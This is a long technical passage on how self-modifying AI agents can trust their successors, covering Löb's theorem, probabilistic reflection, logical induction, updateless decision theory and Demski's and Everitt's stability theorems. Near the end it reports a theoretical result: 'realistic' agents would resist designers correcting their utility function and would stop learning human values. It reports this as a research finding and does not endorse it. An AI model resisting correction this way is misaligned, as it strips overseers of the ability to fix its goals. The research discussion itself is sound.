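Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose a bet pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, for an average of $30. The verifier accepts any bet that it expects to pay more than $20. But the suggester has already seen the coin and proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. Each time, the verifier correctly calculates an expected payout of $30 from what it knows, accepts the bet and collects $10.

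This undermines the general argument that A1 needs. A1 can read A0's program and confirm that A0 takes a bet only after calculating that it is worth more than $20, but even though A0's calculations are all correct, A1 cannot conclude that the bets A0 takes will earn more than $20 on average. A guarantee based on proof avoids this problem, because a proof that the bet pays at least $10 would hold whether or not anyone had looked at the coin.

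The verifier could try to account for the suggester's choice to propose the bet. Suppose the suggester is hostile, has seen the coin with probability q, and proposes the bet unless it has seen heads. The proposal then lowers the chance of heads from 1/2 to (1 − q)/(2 − q), and the bet is worth more than $20 only if q is below 2/3. So the verifier needs to estimate what the suggester knows and wants. But separating the verifier from the suggester was meant to spare A1 from having to understand the suggester, and a more capable successor's suggester will know many things that A1 cannot list.

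In their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff include a version of their agents for uncertain environments but call it a hack. They leave open what a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should have to establish before it acts.

Armstrong observed, however, that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. Its proof assumes that an agent that accepts both φ and "if φ, then ψ" also accepts ψ. If accepting a sentence means giving it a probability of at least 90 per cent, this step fails, because the two premises guarantee only 80 per cent for ψ. If accepting means being certain, the step works, but a different part of Löb's proof can fail, as a 2013 result shows.

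### Certainty to any number of decimal places

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a language with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

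*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through the construction, in which a function P gives each sentence a probability. P must be coherent, meaning that a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models of the theory (the structures that fit its axioms) so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems therefore get probability 1 and contradictions get 0.

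The language also has a symbol that is supposed to stand for P. Ideally, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent probability function P meets this condition. Consider the sentence "P assigns this sentence a probability below 100%". Under the condition, P assigns the sentence less than 100% if and only if P assigns 100% to the claim that it does. That claim is the sentence itself, so P would have to assign it less than 100% if and only if P assigns it 100%, which is a contradiction.

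Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction, which they call the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A system that satisfies it is right about its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but need not know them exactly.

The sentence "you assign me less than 30%" shows why the small error matters. If the system gave it 20%, the reflection principle would make the system certain that the value was below 30%. The system would then be certain of the sentence itself and would have to give it 100%. If the system gave it 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it 0%. The system must therefore give it exactly 30%. It is then certain that the value lies within any range around 30%, however narrow, such as 29.999% to 30.001%, but not which side of 30% it falls on. It gives a probability of 30% to the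 value being very slightly below 30%, so there is no contradiction.

The proof that a suitable P exists for all sentences at once uses a fixed-point theorem. For each candidate P, it considers the set of coherent functions that would be accurate about that candidate. A suitable P is a candidate that belongs to its own set. Take the 30 per cent sentence alone. If the candidate gives it a probability below 30 per cent, an accurate function must give it 100. If the candidate gives it more than 30, an accurate function must give it 0. At exactly 30, any value from 0 to 100 is allowed. When these values are plotted against the candidate's, the graph runs along the top, drops straight down at 30 and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal line on which the two values are equal. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a crossing under certain conditions, and a version of it applies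 to infinitely many sentences. The theorem shows that P exists but gives no method for computing it.

This P also blocks Löb's proof when accepting a sentence means being certain of it. The proof requires the system to be certain that it is certain of the sentence, but the reflection principle makes it certain only that it assigns the sentence a probability above 99 per cent, above 99.9 per cent, and so on.

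### What the system cannot believe about itself in general

The reflection principle is true of P, but P cannot be certain of it as a general statement. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports the stronger result that P cannot give positive probability to its own coherence together with a reflection principle stated inside the language.

The difficulty comes from the sentence "you assign me less than 100%". The reflection principle rules out any value below 100% for this sentence, so P is certain that it is true. Now suppose that in some model the sentence is true, P is coherent and the internal principle holds. In that model P gives the sentence less than 100%, and by the internal principle P is certain that it does. But this is what the sentence asserts, so a coherent P must also give the sentence 100%, which is a contradiction. The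 sentence is therefore false in every model where P is coherent and the internal principle holds, and these models get zero weight because P is certain that the sentence is true.

A1 needs the general statement because it has to refer to A0's beliefs inside quantifiers. The same problem arises with Artemov's selector, which can prove each case of consistency without proving them all together.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It states the introspection principle with a truth predicate, so the principle applies when it is true that φ has a certain probability. Christiano and his co-authors had found Kripke-style theories unsatisfying because they leave many useful self-referential sentences, not only paradoxes, neither true nor false.

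### The button in probabilistic logic

Fallenstein's technical report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", which MIRI announced in 2014, describes how a form of the procrastination paradox returns in Christiano's system. This can happen if each version of the agent presses the button unless P assigns at least 99 per cent probability to Later(n), the statement that some version will press it after step n.

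1. Suppose P(Later(n)) is below 99 per cent.
2. Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so P(Later(n+1)) is also below 99 per cent.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain of this, and therefore certain that the version at step n+1 will press the button.
4. So P(Later(n)) is 100 per cent, which contradicts line 1.

The probability is therefore at least 99 per cent at every step, so every version waits and none presses the button. If the probability is above 99 per cent at every step, P is also certain, for each particular step, that the version there will wait. In ordinary probability theory, if every event in an infinite sequence has probability 0, the probability that at least one occurs is also 0. P can assign 99 per cent instead because, as with the theory T₁, the press can happen at an extra step after all the ordinary ones.

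*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same weakness in reflective oracles, which were developed from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. The oracle must give probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed, but it need not predict that any particular agent will press it. A line of agents that rely on the oracle may therefore never press the button.

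### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could run in principle. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents on day n means a probability of 70 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds sentences to a list of known truths.

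Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the list so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

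Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would risk a limited amount before the prover reached the proof, and would gain 50 cents a day after that.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and the theory proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

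Setting such prices is circular, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would stop the trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some prices leave a trader buying only sentences priced at $1 and selling only those priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm combines the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices close enough to the fixed point that this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

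The price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents as n increases, much as Christiano's P gives 30 per cent to the sentence "my probability is below 30 per cent". If efficient traders can find no pattern in certain distant digits of π, the price of the claim that such a digit is 7 approaches 10 cents.

Logical inductors also come to trust PA in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems becomes almost certain that no PA proof of f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because no theorem of PA rules out structures with extra numbers.

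### The self-trust theorem

Let f choose a later day f(n) for each day n, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that an efficient program can list. For each n, choose a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if the price is above pₙ + δₙ. Between these points, Iₙ rises in a straight line. The theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

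Roughly, the reasoner's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ more than 95 per cent, is at least 95 per cent. Its overall probability for φ can still be low. Suppose it now gives φ 10 per cent, and sees a 4 per cent chance that tomorrow's figure will be above 95 per cent. It must then give at least 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 per cent to φ being true and tomorrow's figure being that high. The rest of the 10 per cent, at most 6.2 per cent, covers cases in which φ is true but tomorrow's figure is lower.

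A trader could profit if the price of that combined case were only 2 cents. The trader would buy one share in it and sell 0.95 of a share in "tomorrow's price is above 95 cents", which trades at 4 cents a share. The sale brings in 3.8 cents, so the trader has 1.8 cents left after the purchase. If tomorrow's price is 95 cents or lower, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the money. If the price is higher, the trader owes 95 cents but holds what is now effectively a share in φ, which sells for more than 95 cents. The trader could exploit the market by repeating this for sentence after sentence.

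Iₙ rises gradually because a sharp cut-off would make the theorem false for some paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "on day f(n), this sentence's price will be below 50 cents". If the price on that day is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that price. With a sharp cut-off at 50 cents, the theorem would require it to defer.

A companion theorem shows that, as n grows, the probability the reasoner assigns to φₙ on day n approaches the probability it expects, on average, to assign to φₙ on day f(n), so it does not keep predicting that it will change its mind in a particular direction.

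If we think of the reasoner on day n as A1 and the same reasoner on day f(n) as A0, A1 trusts A0 without working out what A0 will believe, as the Vingean principle requires. This trust does not end after some number of generations. Every generation uses the same algorithm, and A1 can trust a distant descendant directly because f(n) can be the next day or far in the future.

### What the theorem leaves out

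The theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and no general method can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to get within a given distance of that limit. A1 has to approve its first successor on some particular day, when the shortfall could still be large. Even a small shortfall matters if the event is unlikely. In the example with a 4 per cent chance of a high price tomorrow, a shortfall of one percentage point would lower the guaranteed figure from 95 per cent to (3.8 − 1)/4, or 70 per cent. Each of Fallenstein's billion rewrites, including the first, would need to be far more reliable than this.

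Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". It also cannot select which questions to work on.

Logical inductors partly solve the problem of the coin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficient rule for selecting sentences can pick out a series whose prices are consistently too high or too low by a fixed amount. A suggester limited to such rules could not keep finding bets that look good but lose, but one with more computing time could, and a more capable successor would have such suggesters. Suppose the bet pays $50 if a very distant digit of π is even and $10 if it is odd. A suggester that has calculated the digit is in the same position as one that has seen the coin.

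The theorem also applies only to beliefs, so it covers whether A0's probability for "this pair has sum 8 and product 12" deserves trust, but not whether A0 will write the pair.

### Drugs, forgetting and van Fraassen's principle

Philosophers had already debated a similar principle about ordinary empirical beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 and also called it the reflection principle. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, states it as

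P₀(A | tomorrow's probabilities are P₁) = P₁(A).

P₀ is what you believe today, and the bar means "given that". If you learned that tomorrow you would give rain a 70 per cent chance, you should give it 70 per cent now. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, showing that someone who violates it would accept bets that together are certain to lose money. The trade that enforces self-trust in a logical inductor works similarly, except that an efficient program has to find the bets.

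The standard counterexamples involve people whose memory or judgement gets worse. William Talbott's, from 1991, is about memory loss. Someone who knows that a meeting took place on a Tuesday may expect that in ten years she will have forgotten the day and will give each of the five weekdays a probability of 20 per cent. Under the principle, she should lower her confidence in Tuesday to 20 per cent now, which is absurd. David Christensen's example, from the same year, is about psychedelic drugs. If you expect a drugged drink to convince you tomorrow that you can fly, that is no reason to believe it today. Van Fraassen replied in 1995 that in such cases the person's epistemic self ceases to exist, which Spohn calls a strange response.

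Spohn keeps van Fraassen's principle for favourable changes, such as learning, and adds its mirror image for unfavourable ones:

P₁(A | yesterday's probabilities were P₀) = P₀(A).

Someone who suspects she has forgotten something should defer to her earlier beliefs, if she can find out what they were. The two rules combine into one, that a person should defer to whichever state she judges better. Spohn leaves this judgement to the person whose beliefs are changing.

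Logical inductors avoid the counterexamples because their later prices come from the same algorithm with more theorems and more time. In the model, the reasoner never forgets anything and is never drugged. A rewrite of an agent can have similar effects, by deleting data or installing a faulty rule of inference. Spohn's rule would have A1 defer to A0 if A0 is the better reasoner, but A1 still has to establish whether it is. Spohn also leaves open how to apply the rule to a series of changes, such as a chain of successors.

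Spohn limits his principle to empirical matters and considers mathematics a very different topic. Garrabrant and colleagues start with logic, but suggest that a logical inductor could also learn from observations, such as images from a webcam.

### Estimates that another argument can overturn

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner with revisable estimates might trust itself without Löb's difficulty. It calls such a reasoner a heuristic estimator, which takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker can report only that the statement is proved, disproved or unsettled.

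By default, the estimator treats two events as independent until an argument connects them. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, so if x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime about once in 190 cases. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of those is always even, so they are never both prime, except for 2 and 3. Once someone points this out, the estimator should lower its estimate to almost zero. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

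In 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, respect proofs and not change when someone repeats an argument. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six.

Even a good estimator would be vulnerable to the coin trick. According to the paper, a valid argument will not necessarily bring an estimate closer to the truth, so a hostile suggester could submit only the valid arguments that push the estimate the wrong way. The estimator accepts a set of arguments partly so that others can submit the missing ones, but this helps only if they know them.

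### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

In 2025, Demski and colleagues extended the study of self-trust from beliefs to decisions. Their result assumes that an agent can tell in advance that its later self will choose the best available option. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows this expectation to be wrong by some amount ε and shows that the error passes into the final result without growing. For tiling, ε must shrink to zero uniformly as the agent learns, meaning that one bound must cover every self-modification the agent might consider. Logical induction alone does not supply such a bound, because its theorems guarantee convergence for one list of sentences at a time, and some lists may take far longer than others.

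## Expected-utility maximisers that do not want to change themselves

A proof-based parent must prove that its successor will act well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues use a different test, in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. A1 can therefore trust an A0 that makes mistakes, as long as A1 expects no available change to improve matters. For example, A1 might trust A0 when the only available change is to switch A0 off, but not when it could also correct A0's arithmetic. If A1 and A0 are one machine at different times, the design tiles when earlier versions trust later ones.

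An expected-utility maximiser can apply this test by comparing the expected utility of leaving A0 alone with that of changing it. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that, under two assumptions, an agent who approves of successors like itself must be an expected-utility maximiser. The assumptions are that the agent picks a successor before knowing which situation the successor will face, and that its choices depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes on offer. Approving means that whenever a successor who would choose as the agent would is available, the agent accepts that successor's results.

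For example, suppose a leader wants the average payoff to be as close to $12 as possible. Two situations are equally likely. The first offers a choice of $12 or $20, and the second a choice of $0 or $4. The leader would take $12 in the first and $4 in the second, an average of $8. A successor who took $20 and $4 would average $12, so the leader prefers a successor who behaves differently.

This theorem assumes that the choice of successor does not affect which situation arises. When others can predict what the successor will do, even an expected-utility maximiser can want to change itself.

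### A promise worth making before the toss

Vladimir Nesov described such a case, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules.

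Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer win the $100, and paying only loses $10. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. Both use probabilities updated on what the agent has seen, so both refuse to pay. An agent that follows either theory and hears about the game before the toss would spend up to $45 to rewire itself to pay, because it does not trust its later self to do so otherwise.

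Threats create the same difficulty. An agent that follows these theories might deter an attack if it could promise to retaliate even at a loss to itself, but once attacked, it would not carry out the threat.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. A UDT agent pays Omega the $10, so it has no need to change itself.

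Some philosophers reply that UDT answers a different question, because refusing can be the right act even if the right sort of agent to be is one that pays. Demski resists this distinction in *Coherent Care*, partly on the grounds that an agent is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose. The distinction also does little to help an agent that can rewrite itself, because choosing what sort of agent to be is one of its acts.

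UDT has two versions. Let a policy be a table that lists one action for every observation the agent might make, with its memories counted as part of the observation. Write π for the agent's own policy, u for its utility, and E for an expected value under its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. UDT 1.0 chooses one entry at a time:

π(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a).

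UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once:

π = the policy ρ that maximises E(u | π = ρ).

Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, regardless of what it chooses now, then green has an expected payoff of 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q). Red looks better when q is below one third, so an agent that expects red can choose red both times. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and picks green twice.

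UDT 1.0 goes wrong only because the agent knows which choice it is making. If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, they would share one entry in the table, and the agent would choose green.

### A short proof for agents that choose a whole policy

Some actions in a policy may be self-modifying, meaning they force particular entries elsewhere in the table. Demski and colleagues pair each of these with an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits.

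The effective policy, eff(ρ), describes how an agent with policy ρ will behave. We find it by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin, writing into the table the entries that the action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying action is left. For example, if an agent's policy is to rewire itself on Monday to pay Omega on Tuesday, and its table has "refuse" for Tuesday, its effective policy is to pretend to rewire on Monday and pay on Tuesday. The theorem assumes that this procedure always ends and gives a single result.

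It also assumes policy fairness, the condition that only effective behaviour affects expected utility:

if eff(ρ₁) = eff(ρ₂), then E(u | π = ρ₁) = E(u | π = ρ₂).

The proof that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy is then short:

1. Take any policy ρ that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, so applying the procedure again changes nothing, and eff(eff(ρ)) = eff(ρ).
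3. By policy fairness, ρ and eff(ρ) have the same expected utility.
4. So for every policy with self-modification, there is an equally good one without it.

The agent may still modify itself when changing and not changing have equal expected utility. This does no harm by its own estimate, because the resulting behaviour is also optimal.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single computation fixes every choice in advance, so no agent has to trust another. With only two actions and ten-bit observations, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, or about 10³⁰⁸. Even if the agent could compare them all, it would know every later action in detail, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

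### Trusting choices the agent has not made yet

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice only after the observation arrives, but it may still have good reason to modify itself. In the two-button case, suppose the agent can press green the first time and also force its second choice to be green, which guarantees $10. With q at 0.2, pressing green without forcing the second choice is worth $2 and pressing red is worth $4, so the agent modifies itself.

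A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases. One way is an assumption that Demski and colleagues call policy coordination. If ρ₀ is the policy the agent actually follows, the assumption is that for every policy ρ and every observation o,

if E(u | π = ρ) ≥ E(u | π = ρ₀), then E(u | π(o) = ρ(o)) ≥ E(u | π(o) = ρ₀(o)).

In words, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged alone, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action at the same observation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. By policy fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By policy coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference, because the effective policy never self-modifies.

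The proof does not depend on how the later choices are made. The agent trusts them because of what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

In their refined theorem, the agent reasons about its decision procedure instead. Suppose a self-modifying action m, available now, would force the agent to take action f at a later observation. Let m̂ be the harmless twin of m. Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a now, and V(a, b) that of doing a now and b later.

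B stands for the description "whichever later action belongs to the best pair", and C for "whichever later action looks best when judged alone". The agent can use these descriptions without knowing which actions they pick out. In the table and the proof, a stands for any action that is not self-modifying.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | m forces one entry, at a different observation, and the forced action is not self-modifying | mod(m) = {(o′, f)} |
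| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify and later doing f anyway | V(m) = V(m̂, f) |
| Faith in joint argmax | Leaving the later choice to "whichever belongs to the best pair" is worth at least as much as any particular pair | max V(a, B) ≥ max V(a, b) |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that both descriptions pick out the same action | P(B = C) = 1 |
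| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will later do whatever looks best judged alone | P(π(o′) = C) = 1 |

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. The proof is a chain:

1. V(m) = V(m̂, f), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(m̂, f) ≤ max V(a, b), because m̂ and f are one of the pairs.
3. max V(a, b) ≤ max V(a, B), by faith in joint argmax.
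4. max V(a, B) = max V(a, C), by action coordination.
5. max V(a, C) = max V(a), because the agent is already certain that it will later do C, so adding this as a condition changes nothing.

So V(m) is no higher than the value of the best ordinary action. The agent has no reason to force f, even though it has not worked out what it will do later.

Demski and colleagues call these results mathematical sketches. The paper appeared in the first proceedings of ILIAD, an AI alignment conference. The organisers, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, acknowledge in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that submitters reviewed one another's work, which was assigned at random and often outside their expertise. This matters little for the proofs, which are short enough for readers to check themselves, but the assumptions are more open to dispute.

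### What fairness excludes

Any tiling theorem needs some kind of fairness, since an environment could otherwise punish agents that tile. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, because the agent can walk another way, but punishing it for being written in C++ is not. *Coherent Care* allows a decision problem to depend on what the agent's decision procedure would choose, even in situations that never happen, but not to depend directly on the agent's source code. Omega's game is fair by this standard.

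Many real situations are not policy-fair. Programs use time and electricity, so two programs with the same effective policy can differ in value. Policy fairness therefore gives no value to a rewrite that halves an agent's power bill without changing its behaviour, even though such a rewrite would be worth making. Fairness also leaves out the main reason for building A0, which is that a parent wants a successor that can think better. The agents in these theorems already find the best policy or action by their own estimates, without using any resources.

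The limit on self-modification is just as restrictive. A1 may overwrite one answer in A0's table but cannot replace the program that computes the others. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently never finishes observing the consequences. A 2025 sequel, "Communication & Trust", drops the self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, the sequel instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which he considers an incremental improvement.

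### Whether faith in joint argmax assumes the conclusion

The refined proof uses faith in joint argmax where A1's argument about the registers used "if A0 has proved it, it is true". Each allows an inference from the successor's method to the quality of its results. Löb's theorem does not block faith in joint argmax, but Demski and colleagues assume it rather than derive it from how an agent reasons.

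For an ideal reasoner that knows all its own expected values, the assumption holds automatically. It can work out which action B describes, so V(a, B) is the value of a pair it has already identified. But it can then work out A0's action too, which leaves no cases for the Vingean principle to apply to. It would also know that it will not take any other action, so those actions would have probability zero and expectations conditional on them would be undefined. *Coherent Care* suggests avoiding this by giving every action a small probability.

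The assumption can fail for a limited reasoner. Suppose a chess program estimates that playing a certain knight move next turn would win 60 per cent of the time. Allowing for its own miscalculations, it expects whatever move it eventually chooses to win only 55 per cent of the time. It would therefore prefer to force the knight move now. To have faith in joint argmax, it would need to expect at least 60 per cent from a move it has not yet found. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

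An overconfident agent can also satisfy the inequality. A program that expected its unknown move to win 90 per cent of the time would do so easily, even if it actually won only 40 per cent. The theorem uses only the agent's own expectations, so it shows that the agent will see no reason to change, even though a reason may exist.

Limited reasoning also causes trouble for UDT. A UDT agent acts on a prior that its designers have to supply, while causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary, so commitments based on them could be terrible.

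Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use later information whenever doing so benefits it. Their example is a biased coin, with every possible bias equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and always pays.

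It is unclear how to extend this to knowledge gained by thinking, because the agent's beliefs change without any outside observation. Demski and colleagues propose treating the full list of the agent's beliefs as the observation. A sentence describing the whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, so a logical inductor does not yet have a sensible probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed rules for these long sentences, but the rules still allow the inductor to be certain that none of its probabilities will ever change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further such rules would lead to a more realistic theorem.

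### An assumption that an agent could learn

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), the follow-up, allows faith in joint argmax to fall short by an amount ε and tries to show how experience could reduce ε. Its author, a mathematics doctoral student who gives only the name Ed, published it on a personal website.

The agent faces the same two decisions over many rounds and learns from its rewards what each pair of actions is worth. It cannot safely try out a self-modification, but fine-grained fairness implies that modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify and then taking the action the modification would have forced. The agent can therefore test that pair instead. Ed proves that under certain conditions the average of ε over all rounds so far tends to zero.

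An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it keeps making serious errors. If it made a full-sized error at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make only six in the first million rounds, but it would never stop making them. This is tolerable for small bets but much less reassuring for an irreversible rewrite, where a single error may be enough to cause permanent harm.

Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure also have to become accurate, and Ed offers three routes to this. One is to assume branch independence, so that the agent's current action is no evidence of what it will do at the other observation. Without this assumption, the agent can pick the worse action. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later choice, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better either way. But if taking it is a sign that the later choice will be bad,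 and taking the other is a sign that it will be good, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the second.

Another approach drops branch independence and requires only that the action the agent settles on would be best whatever the later choice. The agent can check this itself, but it may end up with a stable pattern of behaviour worse than another it could have had. The last approach commits the agent to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. This removes the need for both conditions, but an agent that acts only once cannot use it, and it is unattractive if some pairs of actions are disastrous.

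All three routes keep limited self-modification and assume that the changed agent goes on using the same set of beliefs. Ed leaves open what happens if the successor has a separate set, as it would if it were built as an independent machine, which A0 may be.

### Which value functions preserve an agent's goals

UDT is not the only expected-utility theory with a stability result. Everitt and colleagues proved theirs for agents that do update on what they observe. At every step, such an agent chooses both an action a and the policy ρ that its next version will follow. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it values this choice as

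E(u now + γ × the value of following ρ from the next step on),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the agent's current utility function scores the whole future.

Suppose a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy and considers replacing it with one that would act badly in a situation that could come next. The environment responds to the agent's actions, not its code, so the replacement has lower expected utility than the current policy, and the agent does not install it. The same argument applies to the next version, so every version acts optimally by the original utility function. Later versions may still have policies that would act badly in situations they will never reach.

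The result depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface, with a bug that lets it send a command setting its utility to the maximum in every position. An agent they call hedonistic judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it sends the command. An ignorant agent assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to the command and might send it by accident. A realistic agent foresees that its next version would no longer try to win, so it does not send the command.

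Realistic agents update on what they see, yet they do not want to bind themselves. This seems to conflict with counterfactual mugging, but the model cannot represent that problem. In the model, what happens next depends only on what has already happened, while Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. The theorems about UDT allow predictors like Omega, but they restrict self-modification far more than this model, in which a realistic agent may replace its whole policy at any time.

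The conclusion that an expected-utility maximiser will not want to change itself holds only if the agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε may get exponentially worse over time once it can modify itself. This is because of discounting. A loss that begins next step counts only γ times as much now, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε will accept a successor that loses ε/γ. That successor can accept one that loses ε/γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99 and utility between 0 and 1 at each step, total discounted utility is at most 100, and a tolerance of 0.01 could grow to 100 in a little over 900 steps.

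Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in this way, because they never accept a successor that looks worse to them. The growing losses also show how much Ed's result depends on limiting self-modification. In that result the error passes through without growing, but the agent changes only one entry, once, and no successor makes further changes.

### Four kinds of trust

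Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually apply to four relations. Trust between an AI and its later versions is the closest to what they have proved. If a safety property is part of an agent's utility function or decision rule, and the theorems' assumptions hold, the agent will not want to remove it, but the theorems do not show that the property was the right one.

Whether an agent would want to change its decision theory bears on what counts as rational. A decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory does this in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not recommend switching in fair problems, at least for agents that can carry out its calculations. The theorems are probably most useful for this question about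 rationality, since a theory of ideal rationality can assume idealised agents.

Each theorem is about an agent that judges its own later choices by one prior and one utility function. People deciding whether to trust an AI are in a different position, because they may share neither a prior nor a utility function with it and cannot assume that it follows a known decision rule. Demski and colleagues ask whether people in this position would have cause to wish that the AI were different, but they offer no theorem. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, he is now studying when one learning process with limited rationality should come to trust another.

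The remaining relation is an AI's trust in people. Demski and colleagues want an AI that does not try to encourage, prevent or manipulate human attempts to modify it. But in their theorems every modification is the agent's own action, so the theorems don't cover changes that people make. The result about realistic agents suggests that such agents would not meet this aim. If designers specify the initial utility function wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. This is a difficulty for Ed's plan to secure tiling through a commitment to explore.

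## Gödel machines, from proofs to tests

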